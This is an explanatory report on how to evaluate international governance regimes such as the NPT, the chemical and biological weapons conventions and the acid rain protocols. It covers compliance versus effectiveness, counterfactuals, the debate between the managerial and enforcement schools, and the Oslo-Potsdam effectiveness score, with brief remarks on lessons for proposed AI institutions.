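# Evaluating whether governance works: accountability and the lessons of past international regimes

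## What it means to evaluate a regime, and the argument for doing so

Governments use treaties, laws and export controls to limit the dangers of a technology, and companies make pledges for the same purpose. Evaluating one of these means judging, from evidence and against a stated standard, what it has changed. This can be difficult even for the best-known arms control treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970. In the 1960s, people feared a world with twenty or so nuclear-armed states. That has not happened, but it is hard to tell whether the treaty prevented it.

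In March 1963 a reporter asked the US president, John F. Kennedy, whether he still had any hope of a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy answered that without one there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He added that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts nine nuclear powers today (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026): the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

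Having nine nuclear-armed states instead of 25 is weak evidence that the NPT succeeded, because the 25 comes from a loose forecast. Kennedy made it while arguing for a test ban, before the NPT existed. Washington, Moscow and London signed a partial test ban that August, so the condition he had attached to his warning partly lapsed within months. Other forecasts of the time were also wrong. The non-proliferation scholar William Potter recalls one in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (2010). In 1957 US intelligence analysts listed ten leading candidates for nuclear weapons, among them Canada, Japan and Sweden, and expected Sweden's first weapons in about 1961. Sweden had none that year, and the NPT cannot have been the reason, because it did not open for signature until 1968.

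Scholars disagree about how much credit the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty deserves. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts them into optimists and pessimists. Optimists point to the inspections that come with membership, which make cheating riskier, and to people inside each country, such as power plant operators, who have a stake in keeping the rules. Pessimists reply that governments join because they do not want the bomb anyway, and that the treaty has no enforcement mechanism of its own to stop one that changes its mind. CSIS cautiously sides with the optimists, concluding that the treaty has at least made proliferation harder to do and easier to stop. It also concedes that nobody is likely to measure the size of the effect precisely, because there is no world without the treaty to compare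 with ours. A government that drops the idea of a secret programme because inspectors might find it also leaves no evidence for researchers to count.

### The terms, with Japan as the example

Japan was on the 1957 list, ratified the NPT in 1976 and has never built a nuclear weapon, so it is a useful case for defining some terms.

A *regime* is the set of principles, rules and procedures that states use to govern one area, along with any organisations that run them. The nuclear non-proliferation regime includes the NPT, the inspectors, the export controls and the conferences where members review the treaty. A *governance measure* is any single treaty, law, standard, control or pledge meant to change what actors do. The NPT is one, and a Japanese law on nuclear exports would be another.

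A measure has three kinds of results, each further removed from the measure itself. *Outputs* are the rules and reports it produces, such as Japan's inspection agreement and the inspectors' yearly findings. An *outcome* is a change in behaviour, such as Japanese officials keeping uranium and plutonium in civilian use when they otherwise would not have. *Impact* is the reduction in harm, in this case a lower risk of nuclear war. Outputs are easy to count and fill official reports, but almost nobody can directly measure impact, which is the purpose of the treaty.

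*Compliance* is conduct that matches what a rule requires, whatever its cause. *Effectiveness* is the change in behaviour or harm that a measure caused, judged against its purpose. Japan's perfect record of compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits two different accounts of the treaty's effect. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Potter reviews, finds that Japan chose to stay non-nuclear before it decided to ratify, which would mean the treaty had no part in the original choice. Maria Rost Rublee thinks the treaty mattered more slowly, by changing what Japanese elites thought nuclear weapons were worth, after which the commitment gained its own offices and budgets.

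To choose between them a researcher needs a *counterfactual*, a reasoned estimate of what would have happened otherwise. For a whole regime this is the *no-regime counterfactual*: what would have happened had the regime not existed. The effect on the number of nuclear-armed states is then a subtraction:

effect = (nuclear-armed states without the regime) − (nuclear-armed states with it)

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The difficulty is estimating how many would have them without the regime, which nobody can look up. If the number is Kennedy's 25, the regime kept 16 states from arming. If it is nine, as a thorough pessimist would assume, the regime kept none from arming. The regime could also have increased the number of nuclear-armed states, because the treaty promotes civilian nuclear technology, some of which is useful to a weapons programme. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, in a statistical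 study that Potter summarises, found that members were only slightly less prone to pursue weapons, and concluded that the spread of technology offset that restraint.

People who work on AI also use the word "evaluation" to mean running a model through a set of tasks to find out what it can do or how it behaves. Suppose a law requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Companies would learn about their models from these tests, but the law could produce thousands of excellent tests and have no other effect. Evaluating the law means asking whether companies now test or hold back models they would otherwise have released untested, and whether anyone is safer as a result.

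### Four regimes

Under the NPT, five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) agree to pursue disarmament, and all other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty has 190 members, or 191 with North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea joined in 1985 and withdrew in 2003, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran could conceivably leave too. Members of its parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

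The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is older than the treaty. It carries out the treaty's *verification*, which means checking by inspection, measurement or other evidence whether parties do what they have declared or promised. The IAEA's verification of states' nuclear material and facilities is called *safeguards*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges members to destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, sends inspectors to watch the destruction and check civilian chemical plants.

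The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It has no inspectorate, only a small support unit in Geneva. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added verification, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phase out chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every state in the world has ratified it. The parties must reassess their control measures at least every four years, using new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Standing expert panels supply the reports for these reassessments.

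### The argument in four premises

The case for evaluating regimes like these runs as follows.

1. To hold an actor to account, others need a standard and evidence of how the actor performed against it.
2. To improve an institution, the people who run it need evidence of which rules and methods worked.
3. Neither kind of evidence appears unless somebody deliberately evaluates.
4. Anyone who copies an old regime to govern a new technology presupposes that the old one worked.

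If the first three premises hold, a regime that nobody evaluates cannot be held accountable for its results and can improve only by luck. The fourth premise adds that anyone who borrows from such a regime to build a new one is guessing. The third and fourth premises seem the most open to dispute, though the first has an ambiguity that is easy to miss.

*Accountability* is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to others, who can judge it against a standard and impose consequences. The ambiguity is about which actor is held to account. When the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, it needed evidence about Iran's conduct, but not about whether the NPT has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Evidence of compliance is enough to hold a member to account for keeping the rules, but not to hold the governments that wrote, fund and defend the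 rules to account for what the rules achieve. The first premise is plausible for both kinds of accountability, but only the second kind calls for a full evaluation, including the counterfactual.

NPT members do have an occasion for that second job. The treaty provides for a review of its operation every five years, and the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* describes the strengthened review process, adopted in 1995, as a means "to ensure accountability". The last three review conferences ended without an agreed document. In 2026 delegates from 130 states met in New York for four weeks, after which the conference president, Do Hung Viet, announced that there was no consensus on an eight-page draft. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the trouble to a paragraph declaring that Iran can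 never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats there, the US delegation insisted on the language. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

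When a body adopts conclusions only by consensus, every member can veto conclusions about itself. In 2010, Potter had already listed reliance on consensus among the treaty's weaknesses. A scheduled review therefore does not guarantee an evaluation, and anyone defending the third premise must mean more than a meeting every five years.

Another objection is that evidence sometimes emerges without a deliberate evaluation. The IAEA tightened its safeguards after the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition forces found a secret Iraqi weapons programme that inspectors had missed. The agency improved in response to evidence, which is consistent with the second premise, but nobody had commissioned a study of whether inspections worked, so the third premise is too strong as worded. A weaker version still holds, because accidental discoveries of this kind reveal failures but seldom successes. Successful deterrence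 leaves no hidden factory to find. An institution that relied on accidents would learn what to add but have little idea which of its existing rules were worth keeping.

The academic record gives the third premise better support. Forty years after the NPT came into force, Potter found "surprisingly few studies" devoted to its part in nuclear restraint, and observed that advocates and critics mostly asserted the view they preferred. Researchers had studied the question most in the five years before 1995, when a decision depended on the answer, because the treaty's original 25-year term was running out and members had to decide whether to extend it. More research has appeared since. A sequel to the think-tank essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, refers to 13 quantitative studies, with differing results. Deliberate work therefore does produce evidence,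 but it is less clear whether it can produce enough to settle the question. A sceptic could accept the third premise and still doubt that the effort is worthwhile.

The fourth premise matters most to people who want international rules for AI, many of whom take an existing institution as their model. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new bodies and grouped them under seven models, from scientific panels like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to joint laboratories like CERN. Proposals for some kind of "IAEA for AI" were especially common. The review describes what each body would do and what critics have said about it, but Maas and Villalobos acknowledge that they did not always assess the models' weaknesses or their effectiveness in meeting their stated goals. They listed effectiveness first among five directions for further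 research, and thought that studying it could be critical for choosing models that would reduce risks in practice and not only in law.

The gap exists despite extensive scholarship on treaties in general. The many studies Maas and Villalobos cite reach mixed conclusions. Some document treaties that failed to achieve their purposes, and states that kept to the letter of an obligation while evading its substance. Others credit international norms with deep changes, for instance in how states regard wars of territorial conquest. Still others argue that a narrow focus on compliance understates the effect of rules, because rules change how states bargain even when those states are trying to bend them. Maas and Villalobos wanted someone to apply this work to the designs proposed for AI.

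Borrowing from a past regime does not always presuppose that it succeeded. A negotiator may copy a familiar form because other governments will accept it, or study a failed regime to avoid its mistakes. Borrowers can also take only part of a regime. One critic in the review, Stewart, argues that safeguards cannot work for AI systems in the way they do for nuclear material. He suggests that a more modest part of the IAEA's work may hold better lessons, namely the advisory missions in which outside experts assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. Whether such a mission gives useful advice is a much smaller question than whether the NPT stopped the spread of nuclear weapons.

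The premise does apply to anyone who cites the IAEA's record as a reason to build a similar agency. They also have to specify which period of that record they mean, because the agency's powers grew over time. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took on its leading role in non-proliferation with the 1968 treaty, and gained stronger inspection powers only with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Evidence that the agency works with its later powers would be weak support for a new agency with only the early ones.

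## Why a good record of compliance does not show that a regime works

Like Japan's record under the NPT, a good compliance record under other treaties can leave their effect in doubt. The members of the international whaling convention stayed within the catch quotas their own commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, explains that compliance came easily because the quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch for most of the regime's history. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures, so even the record of compliance was partly false.

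### The managerial school

In the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists were optimistic about how states behave under treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, start from the lawyer Louis Henkin's famous remark that nearly all nations keep nearly all their international obligations nearly all of the time. They do not claim to have checked this and doubt that anyone could, asking how a researcher would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore adopt a general tendency to comply as a working assumption. They think it plausible because governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, because following a settled rule takes officials less effort than reopening the question, and because states feel some obligation to obey the law. The legal scholar Timothy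 Meyer (2013), in *IL/IR Symposium*, praises a later review of the literature by Jana von Stein, who concludes that Henkin's claim is false.

When a state does break a rule, Chayes and Chayes expect deliberate cheating to be the exception. Often the treaty is unclear. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty before 1995, forbade import quotas. When American steelmakers wanted protection, US trade lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers nominally volunteered to limit their sales, and it is debatable whether that broke the rule. Other governments can't do what they promised. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their use of chlorofluorocarbons, and most of the rest were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Social and economic change also takes time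 and can go off course, so in any given year a state may be halfway through a change it intends to finish.

On this view, members should therefore settle disputes about meaning, pay for technical help, and make everyone's conduct visible, so that a state has to explain itself to the others. Punishment has only a small role. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell argued that a state that retaliates by breaking the treaty itself hurts the members who kept it and may barely affect the offender. Oran Young, also a political scientist, thought enforcement arrangements "not of much use in international society". Critics named this group of scholars the managerial school, because they treat a breach as a problem to manage.

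Chayes and Chayes do not expect perfect compliance either. Drivers on American interstates average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and most communities tolerate this. The United States likewise kept the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in force during years of argument over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which Moscow eventually admitted was a breach and agreed to remove. Chayes and Chayes count this as a success for persuasion, but Washington had also tied the issue to progress on future arms agreements, which looks much like a penalty.

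### The orchestra that plays easier pieces

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept most of this description but object to the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters. They explain why with a story about school orchestras.

Counting an orchestra's mistakes shows almost nothing about the effect of cutting rehearsals unless the count allows for the difficulty of the pieces. Suppose a school board member suspects that rehearsals are a waste of money. Her district has cut them by 75 percent, while a rival district has kept its music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in each and finds that the orchestras in both make few mistakes, and about the same number, so she concludes that rehearsals do nothing for the music. But the orchestras in her district may have avoided embarrassment by playing Haydn where they would once have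 tried Mahler or Stravinsky.

States choose their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may only show that the rules were easy to follow. *Depth of cooperation* is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what states would have done from the situation when they signed, or from the trend in the years before, but admit that both estimates are crude.

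Some arithmetic makes clear what a compliance record leaves out. If a state's *shortfall* is the gap between what a treaty requires and what the state does, then:

effect = depth − shortfall

A compliance record measures only how far a state falls short of what a regime requires, so it doesn't show how much the regime changed the state's behavior. Suppose a treaty requires a 30 percent cut in some pollutant, and a state that would have cut 28 percent anyway cuts 30. Its record is perfect, but the treaty accounts for only two percentage points of the cut.

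### How much cooperation a threat can support

Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading countries to explain why states might avoid deep agreements. Without a treaty, each country charges a tariff of 100 percent. A treaty would cut both tariffs by the same proportion, and both countries would gain. But each would gain even more, for a while, by keeping its own tariff up while the other cut, because it would benefit from its partner's lower tariff and still give its own industries the protection they want. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

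The temptation to cheat rises quickly with the size of the cut. In the simple payoff formula in the paper's appendix, the extra gain from cheating grows with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the gain. The benefit of the treaty rises more slowly.

The threat of losing the treaty keeps countries from cheating. If one country breaks the agreement, the other abandons it for a set number of periods and both return to high tariffs. The threat works only if a country expects to lose at least as much from this as it would gain by cheating. The harm to the victim doesn't affect this calculation, so a "fair" punishment that matches the harm could be too small to deter cheating.

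Future losses also count for less than present gains. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a benefit one period away is worth 95 percent of the same benefit today, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as:

gain from one period of cheating ≤ treaty benefit per period × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …)

The bracket has one term for each period of punishment. A cheat loses 0.95 of a period's benefit if punished for one period, and 0.95 + 0.90, or about 1.85, if punished for two. For a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, from 100 to 95, the gain from cheating falls between those two figures, so it takes two periods of punishment to deter cheating.

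Under endless punishment, a country that cheats loses 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 times the benefit of one period. The temptation to cheat grows with the size of the tariff cut and equals that loss at a cut of 37.19 percent, which would bring tariffs down to about 63. The model has no harsher punishment, so a treaty with a deeper cut would fail even though both countries might prefer it to the one they can sustain.

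The 37 percent depends on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose, and it is not an estimate for any real pair of countries. With a discount factor of 0.90, endless punishment would cost only nine periods' benefit and the ceiling would be lower. The model also assumes that:

- each country acts as a single calculating player and notices when the other cheats;
- each loses when the other raises its tariff;
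- each has one best tariff in reply to any tariff of the other's, and it is above zero even if the other charges nothing;
- rounds of retaliation settle down and do not escalate for ever.

The general result, that deeper agreements need stronger threats, still holds if the numbers change, but only when countries are tempted to cheat. Countries that agree on procedures for emergencies at sea gain nothing by ignoring them, so those rules need no enforcement. The schools disagree mainly over how many important treaties resemble the tariff game, and Downs and colleagues concede that this is hard to settle because nobody can directly observe what governments want.

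### What the treaties themselves suggest

Cold War arms control fits the enforcement school's account reasonably well, because neither side had to give up much that it had planned. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, but the United States was building none at the time and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. The second agreement left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

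Later arms treaties are harder for the school to explain. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent, but had no real provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system then disappeared, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. That may be right, but it also excludes the cases that are hardest for their theory to explain.

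Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a ship could discharge with its ballast water, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments instead required separate ballast tanks, which keep oil and water apart. Owners had to pay for the tanks and give up cargo space, yet compliance was close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes stress that authorities can easily check whether a ship has the tanks, whereas they could hardly monitor what a captain pumped out at sea. Downs and colleagues stress that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. The new rule made cheating both easier to detect and more expensive, so this case cannot show which mattered more.

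In trade, enforcement grew as cooperation deepened. Under GATT, the losing side could veto a ruling, and members used formal sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, adopts rulings automatically unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement. But they also concede that new technology, shifting prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, which weakens the case for both schools.

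*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) reports a broader test, in which Downs and two colleagues read 50 multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, fine or other enforcement procedure. The researchers scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth, and found a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. There would be no obvious reason for a correlation that strong if governments considered enforcement irrelevant.

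Downs's result is still weak evidence that enforcement produces cooperation. He calls his measure of depth "admittedly crude". He compared states' behaviour when they signed an agreement with later published accounts of its impact, so the agreement could be credited with improvements that would have happened anyway. Raustiala points out that economic collapse in the former Soviet states produced perfect compliance with many environmental treaties because pollution fell along with output. In a before-and-after comparison, that could be scored as deep cooperation. Most of the agreements are also at the bottom of the enforcement scale, so the result depends heavily on the other fifteen.

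Downs himself raises a further problem. The correlation shows that governments attach enforcement provisions to their deeper agreements, but governments could be wrong about what works. A better test would compare deep agreements that differ only in enforcement, but few deep agreements lack it. The exceptions he cites, such as ambitious fishing agreements with weak enforcement, had poor compliance. Researchers have since pooled studies of many treaties to examine enforcement clauses more directly.

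The managerial school also points out that treaty bodies rarely punish anyone, but Downs replies that a deterrent that works is also rarely used, so this evidence fits both theories. He also doubts the innocent explanations for breaches. Negotiators may leave a clause vague on purpose because they could not agree on a clear one, and officials may neglect a treaty because nobody in power is pressing them to carry it out. In such cases, offering to clarify the text or train the staff would probably achieve little.

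Defenders of shallow treaties can argue that they are only a first step, as with the ozone agreements, which began in 1985 with no required cuts and whose members had agreed by 1990 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons completely. Of the 50 agreements Downs examined, 14 started with wide membership, soft obligations and no coercion, and nearly a third of those appeared to have achieved nothing. Seven others started with few members and much stronger enforcement. They reached deeper cooperation, and their membership grew by an average of 308 percent. Seven is a very small group, and the scores have the same weaknesses as before, but the figures are evidence against the idea that strict rules must keep states from joining.

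### The opposite mistake

A breach does not prove that a treaty failed. Suppose a second state accepts the same 30 percent target for the same pollutant. Its emissions would have risen by 5 percent without the treaty, but it cuts them by 20 percent. The depth is 35 points and the shortfall is 10, so the effect is 25 points. This state is in breach, yet the treaty has changed its emissions by more than ten times as much as those of the state with the perfect record. Ranking the two by compliance would put the state the treaty changed less in first place, and might encourage governments to promise less next time.

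Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, gives reasons why low compliance might often go with a large effect. A government may join a human rights treaty knowing that the country will fall short, in order to put pressure on its successors or to help campaigners at home. The political scientist Beth Simmons, whose work he cites, found that ratifying such treaties can improve a country's practices where citizens organise and courts are independent. Breaking a rule can also be a way of bargaining over what it means. Meyer shows that low compliance and a large effect can go together, but not how often they do.

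Some political scientists concluded that their field should drop compliance. Lisa Martin, in an essay called "Against Compliance", argued that researchers should instead study the results policymakers care about, such as lower tariffs or less torture. Putnam (2020), in *Resurrecting Compliance in Assessing Law's Impact on Behavior*, calls this an over-correction. She compares describing the influence of law without a concept of compliance to describing a sudden rainstorm without the concepts of wet and dry. Researchers can also ask how far a state fell short of or exceeded a requirement, and which way it is moving, but only if they have some idea of what the rule requires. States often disagree about that, and Putnam thinks the disagreements deserve study because they help decide who bears the burden of a rule.

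Putnam is right that compliance is worth measuring. Nobody can calculate a shortfall in the equation above without first establishing what the treaty required. Holding a member to its promises also depends on evidence of compliance, which has to come from real verification because a member can appear to comply when it does not, as Iraq did with its nuclear promises until 1991. Chayes and Chayes claim only that compliance may be a "fair first approximation" to effectiveness. This seems reasonable for a treaty that demands a real change and aims at the right behaviour, but someone still has to find out whether the treaty does both.

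Meyer sets out the four possible combinations of compliance and effect:

| | The treaty changed conduct | The treaty changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The parties complied** | Tanker owners after 1978 fitted separate ballast tanks despite the cost and the lost cargo space. | Russia accepted a Kyoto Protocol target measured against its emissions in 1990. The collapse of the Soviet economy had already cut them heavily. |
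| **The parties did not comply** | Worked case: a state promises a 30 percent cut and achieves 20 percent, when its emissions would otherwise have risen by 5 percent. | Oil discharges from tankers before 1978 ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. |

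## Scoring a regime against no regime and against the best possible result

A treaty can change what states do and still leave most of the problem unsolved. In 1992 the political scientist Arild Underdal separated the question of whether a regime mattered from the question of whether it solved the problem. Researchers answer the first by comparing what happened with the no-regime counterfactual, and the second by comparing it with the *collective optimum*, the best result the parties together could have achieved.

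Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, combined the two comparisons in one score. Scholars call this approach the Oslo-Potsdam method, after Underdal's university and the institute where Sprinz worked:

E = (AP − NR) ÷ (CO − NR)

AP is actual performance, NR is what performance would have been with no regime, and CO is the collective optimum. The distance from NR to CO is the most any regime could have achieved, and E is the share of that distance the actual regime covered. E runs from 0 for a regime that changed nothing to 1 for one that reached the optimum.

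Suppose a group of countries emits 70 units of a pollutant a year under a treaty. Without the treaty they would have emitted 100, and with perfect cooperation they would emit 40. The score is (70 − 100) ÷ (40 − 100), or 0.5. But if cleaner furnaces were about to spread anyway, and emissions without the treaty would have been 80, the score is (70 − 80) ÷ (40 − 80), or 0.25, which is half as high for the same actual emissions.

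Changing the optimum also changes the score:

| Emissions without the treaty | Score if the optimum is 40 | Score if the optimum is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 120 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

A minister who negotiated the treaty could argue for a score of 0.83 and an opponent for 0.25, even if they accept the same measurements. The minister would assume that things would have gone badly without the treaty and that the best possible result was modest, while the opponent would assume the opposite. If anyone's budget or reputation depends on the score, it matters a great deal who supplies the counterfactual.

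A small error in NR changes the score by about (1 − E) ÷ (CO − NR) per unit of error, ignoring the sign, and a small error in CO changes it by about E ÷ (CO − NR) per unit. Getting the counterfactual right therefore matters more when a regime scores low, and getting the optimum right matters more when it scores high.

### Estimating the terms for acid rain

Helm and Sprinz tried the formula on two European agreements against acid rain. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its parties to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent between 1980 and 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required its parties to keep their 1994 nitrogen oxide emissions at or below the 1987 level. They scored emissions, an outcome in this report's terms, because impacts such as the recovery of lakes and forests are slow and governments can ignore outputs such as rules on paper.

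Helm and Sprinz took actual performance from a European monitoring programme. For the sulphur counterfactual, teams in ten countries each interviewed at least one senior expert from government, one from environmental groups and one from academia. The teams asked how much the expert's government would have cut emissions over the period without the regime. One long-standing specialist answered the same question for every country, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers where they differed. For nitrogen, they had only the specialist's estimates.

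They derived the optimum from these answers by treating the counterfactual as a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each country's choice is its best reply to the choices of the others. Sulphur drifts across borders, but a self-interested government counts only the damage at home. Suppose a country would have cut its emissions by 30 percent on its own, and cutting one more tonne would then cost €100. The government would have stopped there, so it presumably values the domestic damage from that tonne at €100. If the tonne does another €100 of damage abroad, the countries together gain from cutting every tonne that costs less than €200 to cut. In the collective optimum, the country therefore keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost €200.

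Helm and Sprinz did this for all the countries at once, using cost curves from a computer model of acidification and data on where each country's pollution lands. They still had to assume how damage grows once pollution exceeds the level an ecosystem tolerates, either in proportion to the excess or with its square. They preferred the square, because with proportional damage a further cut would be worth as much in a nearly clean environment as in a heavily polluted one.

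| | Sulphur, 1980–1993 | Nitrogen oxides, 1987–1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut expected without the regime | 41% | 11% |
| Actual cut | 49% | 14% |
| Optimal cut, if damage rises with the square | 62% | 21% |
| **Score** | **0.39** | **0.31** |
| Optimal cut, if damage rises in proportion | 76% | 45% |
| **Score** | **0.24** | **0.11** |

On these estimates, the regime accounts for only eight percentage points of the 49 percent cut in sulphur. Bulgaria cut its sulphur by 31 percent, enough to meet the protocol's target, but the experts thought it would have cut 30 percent without the regime, and its optimum was a 73 percent cut. It scored 0.01. The United Kingdom never signed the Helsinki Protocol, but it cut 35 percent when the experts expected 29 percent without the regime, and it scored 0.14.

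The nitrogen score is the less reliable of the two. If governments would have cut 13 percent without the regime rather than 11 percent, and the optimum stayed the same, the score would fall from 0.31 to about 0.13. A single expert could easily be wrong by two points. In practice the optimum would change too, because Helm and Sprinz calculated it from the same estimate.

Because the optimum is derived from governments' own choices, a government that cares little about pollution appears to suffer little damage from it, so the optimum requires little of that country. Portugal's "optimal" result was an 8 percent increase in sulphur emissions. The experts thought that its emissions would have risen by 20 percent without the regime. They actually rose by 13 percent, and Portugal scored 0.59.

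The formula can't score Austria, which would have cut emissions by 80 percent without the regime and whose optimum was also 80 percent. That left nothing for the regime to add, so the formula divides by zero. Helm and Sprinz gave Austria the maximum score because it actually cut emissions by 82 percent, but that isn't evidence that the regime worked.

The experts allowed for the collapse of Eastern Europe's economies, which Helm and Sprinz (1999) discussed in an earlier version of the study. But the cost curves did not fully reflect the collapse and may have overstated the cost of cutting emissions there. If cuts cost less, the optimum would be more demanding and the scores lower. Helm and Sprinz therefore advise caution about the region's very high scores, such as Russia's 0.86 for sulphur.

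### Scores by category

Edward Miles, Underdal and several colleagues used a simpler method in a 2002 book. They had specialists place regimes in ranked categories on two scales, one for how much behaviour changed and one for how nearly the regime had solved the problem. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) describe the results in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*. The researchers divided 14 regimes, including one for nuclear non-proliferation, into phases and components to get 37 usable cases. On a scale from 0 for the lowest category to 1 for the highest, the average was 0.66 for behavioural change and 0.46 for problem-solving.

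These averages are not comparable with the 0.39 for sulphur, because a ranked category shows that one regime did better than another but not by how much. Helm and Sprinz also complained that an early version of the scales gave the same lowest score to every regime that made matters worse, however much harm it did, which biases the average upwards.

Keeping two scores does have an advantage: it can help a government decide where to spend more effort, because very different treaties can have the same Oslo-Potsdam score. A treaty that cuts emissions from 100 to 70 when the optimum is 40 scores 0.5, and so does one that cuts them from 44 to 42. The first treaty made a large cut but left emissions 30 above the optimum, while the second cut them by only 2 because they were already close to it.

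Either kind of score can be unfair to the people who run a regime. In data from Miles and colleagues, the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one when a capable regime faced a well-understood problem with little conflict of interest, but one to eight when a weak regime faced an uncertain problem and sharply conflicting interests. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that a regime may do well because of good design or because its problem is easy. For example, only a limited number of plants made ozone-depleting chemicals, while millions of people could smuggle endangered species. Governments also design institutions to suit the problem, so comparing treaties makes it hard to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the problem.

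The scores are still of some use for learning. Breitmeier and colleagues found that regimes did better when they added to knowledge of the problem. But when the researchers used such factors to predict how individual regimes would change over time, they predicted many of the improvements and none of the declines.

### Young's objections

The method's most prominent critic was Oran Young, who had also doubted that enforcement is of much use between states. He set out his case in *Inferences and Indices* (2001), and Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal replied point by point in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003).

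Some games have several Nash equilibria. If two countries need to agree on a radio frequency, any frequency will do as long as both use it, and game theory can't predict which one they will pick. Hovi and colleagues accept that game theory does not supply a single counterfactual in such cases. Stricter versions of the concept, including one that excludes outcomes that rest on empty threats, leave one equilibrium in some games and many in others. Hovi and colleagues add that a small change in a model, such as which player moves first, can change its prediction completely.

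Hovi and colleagues suggest focusing on the direction of change. If the estimate of the counterfactual is wrong by about the same amount before and after a regime adopts a new rule, a researcher can still tell whether the regime became more effective. That may be enough for officials who want to know whether a reform helped, but a legislature asking whether the regime was worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect.

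Young also thought that a Nash equilibrium leaves no room for cooperation, so that using it as the baseline would exaggerate what regimes achieve. Hovi and colleagues reply that players need not be selfish. In one-round experiments where people can keep money or pay it into a common pot, purely selfish players would pay nothing, but people pay in 40 to 60 percent on average. Their other reply seems stronger. The acid rain counterfactual came from experts who knew how far governments already cooperated, so nobody had to assume that governments didn't cooperate.

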